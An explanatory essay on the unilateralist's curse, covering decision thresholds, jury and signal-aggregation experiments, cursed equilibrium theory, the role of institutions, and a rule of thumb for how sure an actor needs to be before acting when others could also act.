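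An actor that has just become able to act should hold back if its evidence is no better than the others' was. If it has a test that is right 95% of the time, a favourable result outweighs the earlier refusals and makes it 68% sure that acting is good. It should be more careful if many others became able to act at the same time, for instance because the technology became cheaper. Suppose five new actors appear after the favourable report, each with a signal that is right 75% of the time, and must decide without seeing one another. Any one of them alone should act on a favourable signal, but in the symmetric equilibrium each acts on a favourable signal only 13% of the time.

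## Whether people reason this way, and whether they can

The thresholds so far assume that an actor supposes everyone else is holding back, works out what their restraint would imply, and adjusts its decision. In experiments, people adjust in the right direction in simple voting games, but they become hardly more cautious as the number of possible actors grows. They also respond much better to choices they have seen others make than to those they have to imagine.

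### Juries in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, put people in groups of three or six and gave each person private information about a decision like a jury's. Some groups needed a majority to convict and others needed unanimity, and some could talk before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of the people whose information pointed to innocence voted to convict anyway. This is roughly what Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts, and it corresponds to holding back despite a favourable signal in the unilateralist's curse.

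The groups' verdicts fitted the theory less well. With signals that are 75% accurate, the theory predicts that a jury of six will convict 15% of innocent defendants if it must be unanimous, and 4% if four votes are enough. For three jurors, it predicts 11% under unanimity and 16% under majority rule. In the experiment, juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

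Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the verdicts in groups that didn't talk by assuming that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and that they expect the same of others. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit frees the defendant, while under majority rule it often doesn't change the verdict.

Mistakes matter in the same way for potential unilateralists. Suppose five actors whose signals are right 75% of the time follow the symmetric equilibrium, but each has a 5% chance of going ahead when they meant to hold back. The group then carries out 56% of bad initiatives instead of 43%, and its error rate rises from 28.8% to 33.6%.

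### A direct test of the curse

A jury experiment tests the curse only by analogy, whereas *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) studied people who shared a goal but had different information, and any one of whom could bring about an event for everyone. The paper reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847 more. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. One of the paper's real examples is the horsepox genome, which a single team synthesised and published although other researchers might have refrained for fear of helping someone make a weapon.

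Lewis and colleagues found that people often went ahead when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even if others might know more. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from doing things that looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. Fear of responsibility reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. It therefore seems to help least in large groups, where the curse is worst.

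*Unilateralist*, a 2025 computer simulation by Baldava, reconstructs one of the games. A reward is in box A or box B, with equal probability. The group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member gets a private tip and the probability that it is right, which can be anything from 51% to 100%. This is almost the same as the earlier model in which actors know the accuracy of their own signals but not of anyone else's.

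In Baldava's approximation of the players' behaviour, a typical player in a group of three insisted on B only if at least 76% sure. Raising the reward from one cent to one dollar increased this to about 80%. Adding players had almost no effect, with the figure rising by less than three points between a group of three and a group of a hundred. The next table shows the error rates that follow if everyone requires 76%, compared with equilibrium and with naive players:

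| Number of players | Confidence required in equilibrium | Error rate in equilibrium | Error rate if all require 76% | Error rate if all are naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 29.7% |
| 5 | 82% | 14.5% | 16.0% | 38.2% |
| 20 | 93% | 7.4% | 34.7% | 49.8% |
| 50 | 97% | 4.4% | 47.4% | 50.0% |

The players' habitual caution suits a group of three and does little harm in a group of five. With twenty players, the group insists on B in 69% of the cases where that is a mistake. Differences between players make this worse, because the least cautious member decides. If their thresholds vary around 76% as widely as Baldava assumes, the group insists on B in about 78% of those cases.

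### Seeing and supposing

Lewis and colleagues' players had to guess how other people would behave, so they might have misjudged the people even if they reasoned well about the information. A 2014 experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa avoids this problem by using computers as the other voters. According to *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), the experimenters drew a ball at random from a jar of ten, and the participant and two computers voted on whether it was red or blue. The participant's vote mattered only if the computers disagreed, in which case the right vote was blue.

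When everyone voted at once, 22% of participants consistently voted blue. When participants saw the computers' votes first, 76% voted blue every time their vote mattered. The two versions call for the same vote, as Dekel and Piccione's theorem about voting in sequence would suggest, but most people recognized this only when they could see the disagreement. *Hypothetical Expected Utility* (2021) stresses that the task was simple because participants didn't have to outwit anyone. It attributes the failure to people not understanding the connection between their vote mattering and the colour of the ball, and it explains overbidding in auctions in much the same way.

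This suggests that a record of who has considered an initiative and declined would help a potential unilateralist more than advice to imagine such people. But a record isn't always possible, and about a quarter of the participants still made mistakes after seeing the votes.

### Cursed equilibrium

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed a theory of this failure in 2005. In a "cursed equilibrium", people correctly predict how often others will act but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, list experiments on auctions, bargaining, betting and juries in which people neglected this connection.

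The theory has one parameter, χ (the Greek letter chi), which runs from 0 to 1. A person with a given χ responds to others as though their behaviour were

χ × (their average behaviour) + (1 − χ) × (their actual behaviour, given what they know).

At χ = 0 this is the ordinary equilibrium. At χ = 1 the person sees no connection between what others do and what they know. Here is how it works for an actor with a favourable signal that is 75% accurate, when the four others are naive:

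1. All four others hold back from 0.4% of good initiatives and 31.6% of bad ones.
2. The actor is 75% sure that the initiative is good, so on average it expects all four to hold back 8.2% of the time.
3. If χ is 1, it uses 8.2% for good and bad initiatives alike. Their restraint then tells it nothing, and it stays 75% sure.
4. If χ is 0.5, it uses figures halfway between the average and the truth, 4.3% for good initiatives and 19.9% for bad ones. Bayes' rule then gives a 39% chance that the initiative is good.

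In general, the actor's confidence is χ × 75% + (1 − χ) × 3.6%, a weighted average of the naive figure and the correct one. It reaches 50% when χ is 0.65. If all five actors have a χ of at least 0.65, everyone behaving naively is an equilibrium again, and the unilateralist's curse returns in full. The threshold is 0.5 with three actors and never exceeds 0.67 with more.

A smaller χ raises the error rate less. If all five actors have a χ of 0.5, they act on 70% of their favourable signals in equilibrium, while actors who reason correctly act on 43%. The error rate is 32.1% when χ is 0.5, compared with 28.8% for actors who reason correctly and 38.2% for naive ones.

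Eyster and Rabin's theory treats every game as if the players chose their complete plans at the start, so it can't explain why people do better when they vote second. Fong and colleagues extend it to games in stages, in which players revise their beliefs too little after each stage. A player's belief in any possibility never falls below χ times what it was one stage earlier. In the example, an actor with a χ of 0.5 is 26% sure the initiative is good after watching the four others decline one after another, but 39% sure if it only supposes that they all decline.

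*Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* assumes instead that people neglect the link between events and choices they haven't observed. This fits Esponda and Vespa's experiment more directly, because people who see a vote can draw the right conclusion from it. On either theory, actors who see one another's choices should make fewer mistakes than actors who have to imagine them.

### Combining the evidence

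An actor that treats others' restraint as evidence still has to combine it with its own evidence. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (2026), Piccione and Rubinstein asked students to estimate the chance that a newborn who tests positive on two independent tests for a very rare genetic trait has the trait. Of the newborns who test positive on the first test, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on the second, 20% do.

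If one newborn in a hundred has the trait, the answer is 98.3%. A positive result on the second test multiplies the odds by about 25, raising the probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5, so it is strong evidence even though the trait remains unlikely. In three versions of the question, each with 91 to 97 respondents, only 1% to 3% answered correctly. About 60% multiplied the two percentages, averaged them, took the larger one, or used a similar shortcut. The students had no financial reason to get it right, and Piccione and Rubinstein don't claim the same proportions would hold elsewhere.

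They then worked out what would happen if jurors used these shortcuts under a unanimity rule. Averaging is exactly right when guilt and innocence are equally likely and both errors are equally bad. A juror is then on the borderline when her own evidence and the others' votes point equally strongly in opposite directions, and the average is 50% at that point.

But if jurors want to be more than 50% sure of guilt, a large jury that averages almost never convicts anyone. Likewise, in a large group of potential unilateralists who average, somebody almost always goes ahead. Suppose an actor will hold back only if it is at least 60% sure that the initiative is bad. Judging by its own evidence, the chance is 10%; judging by the restraint of a thousand others, it is nearly 100%. The average is about 55%, so the actor goes ahead, and it would do so however many others held back. In a large enough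 group, someone will almost certainly have evidence like this.

### Firms that appear to correct

Oil companies seem to do better than students at this kind of reasoning. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study of federal auctions by Kenneth Hendricks, Joris Pinkse and Robert Porter, and describes the firms' bidding as impressively rational. The outside firms that roughly broke even against better-informed neighbours also seem to have allowed for what it might mean if a neighbour did not bid.

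These firms had advantages that most potential unilateralists lack. They bid on many tracts, drilled the ones they won, and paid for their own mistakes. A company that kept overpaying could see it in its accounts, as the Atlantic Richfield engineers did, and could lower its bids without understanding why it was losing money. Someone deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery may face that choice only once. Others would bear most of the harm from publishing, and someone who holds back may never learn what would have happened. The oil firms' experience shows that organisations can learn to correct their bids, but not that people will make a similar correction without such feedback.

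### Priors, sums and scales

Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could apply the threshold in practice, because people have limited ability to calculate, even leaving biases aside, and the values at stake seldom come as numbers that are easy to compare. They concluded that the method might typically be infeasible, and the experiments considerably support this conclusion.

The objection that people have unequal priors is weaker. Bostrom and colleagues raised it against Aumann's agreement theorem, not against the threshold. An actor that supposes it is decisive needs only its own estimates of how likely the others are to hold back from a good initiative and from a bad one. Equal priors make these estimates easy, but the correction doesn't require them.

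In the two-signal model, for example, a naive actor with a 75% signal follows that signal whenever its prior is between 25% and 75%. Its restraint therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 anywhere in that range, and others don't need to know its exact prior. An actor with a 20% prior that an initiative is good will hold back whatever its signal, so its restraint is not evidence. An actor with an 80% prior will always go ahead, so nobody else is ever decisive.

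Comparing values is difficult in any deliberate choice. A naive actor also has to judge whether an initiative would do more good than harm, and the correction adds only the question of how sure the actor should be of that judgement. The correction requires a rough idea of how much worse one error is than the other, but so does deciding alone.

The limits on calculation are the most serious of the three doubts. The experiments show that most people don't make the correction unprompted, and make clear why Bostrom and colleagues also wanted simpler norms. But people who can't solve for an equilibrium may still be able to follow a rule that approximates it.

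### Where institutions do the work

Individuals may not need to correct for the curse where an institution, such as treaty talks or drug trials, does it for them. Armstrong compares this to an argument associated with the statesman Edmund Burke, that traditions and institutions contain a collective wisdom about how things should work. Armstrong writes that one needn't accept Burke's philosophy to see that institutions adapt to past problems and try to prevent them from recurring. Courts, markets and universities are adversarial, and can get good results from people who are biased in different directions.

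The protection fails where there is little past experience to adapt to, which is why Armstrong worries about rare disasters and new technologies. In the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous, he says, researchers relied on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities, and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. These are normal ways of checking the safety of research, but they weren't designed for small risks of enormous harm.

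He also argues that a small firm can worry less, because regulators can usually deal with a harmful product afterwards. A very large technology company can give a product to so many people so quickly that regulators may be unable to remove it if it is popular. Such a company should therefore weigh considerations like the unilateralist's curse before launching, as should a firm that knows its regulator is corrupt or controlled by the industry.

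Armstrong's division between protected and unprotected cases is sensible, but it means the correction is needed in the hardest cases. Where institutions are weak, feedback is also scarce, so people have had the least chance to learn from mistakes the way the oil firms did. An alternative in some of these cases is to limit the number of people who can act, which doesn't require anyone to reason better. Baldava reports that Lewis and colleagues suggest this.

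### A usable rule of thumb

An actor that wants to correct for the curse on its own must first notice that it is in a unilateralist situation. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* is an essay for people who campaign on behalf of AI systems that may deserve moral consideration. It suggests asking how likely it is that others have already had the idea and, depending on the answer, why they haven't or why nobody has acted on it.

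The essay also recommends a higher bar for acting, but admits that this gives little guidance on where to set it. For that, an actor needs three rough estimates:

- **How many others are able to act.** It should include those who gave up the ability because they judged the initiative to be bad.
- **How independent their judgements are.** Twenty actors who rely on the same three reports should count as about three.
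- **Why they are holding back.** If three-quarters of twenty actors would hold back whatever the merits, each for its own reasons, they should count as about five.

An actor can count the separate actors, including itself, that might go ahead if the evidence convinced them. A simple rule is then to go ahead only if its chance of being wrong is less than one divided by that number. With five actors this means being more than 80% sure, and with twenty, more than 95% sure.

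In the model with private tips, this rule gives error rates of 14.6% for five actors, 8.9% for twenty and 7.6% for fifty, compared with 14.5%, 7.4% and 4.4% for the exact equilibrium thresholds. The rule fails if no evidence can be strong enough to justify acting. For example, five actors whose signals are never more than 75% accurate would always hold back, and they would do better to choose one of them to decide.

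The threshold doesn't have to be exact, though large errors in either direction are costly. This table shows the same model with five actors:

| Confidence everyone requires | Misses a good initiative | Carries out a bad one | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (naive) | 0.1% | 76.3% | 38.2% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 58.2% | 29.4% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 37.6% | 20.2% |
| 82% (equilibrium) | 13.7% | 15.2% | 14.5% |
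| 90% | 34.9% | 4.9% | 19.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 1.2% | 30.6% |
| 99% | 90.4% | below 0.1% | 45.2% |

One actor deciding alone would be wrong 25% of the time, and the group does better than that with any threshold from 65% to 92%. Undercorrecting leads to harmful initiatives, while overcorrecting leads to missed benefits that may go unnoticed. If a harmful initiative would be much worse than missing a beneficial one, it is better to err towards a high threshold.

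An actor that can't tell whether there are five or twenty actors could require 88%. If they all do this, the error rate is 17.4% with five actors and 12.9% with twenty.

Estimating independence and motive correctly matters as much as counting the actors. If twenty actors really make only three separate judgements, but each uses the 93% threshold for a group of twenty, the error rate is 33%, compared with 18% if they count themselves as three. Now suppose the twenty have independent evidence, but each has a 75% chance of holding back for an unrelated reason. The error rate is then 26% if those who are free to act still use the 93% threshold, 17% if they count the group as five and use 82%, and 37% if they ignore the others altogether.

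Some situations call for a correction to timing instead. The essay on digital minds notes that launching something long before anyone else would have is evidence of launching too early. Waiting until closer to when others would probably act reduces that risk without giving up the initiative. The actor can also improve its evidence. In the essay's example, ten organisations each misjudge a bad initiative 10% of the time, so there is a 35% chance that none goes ahead. If critics inside and outside each organisation can reduce the error rate to 3%, that chance rises to 74%.
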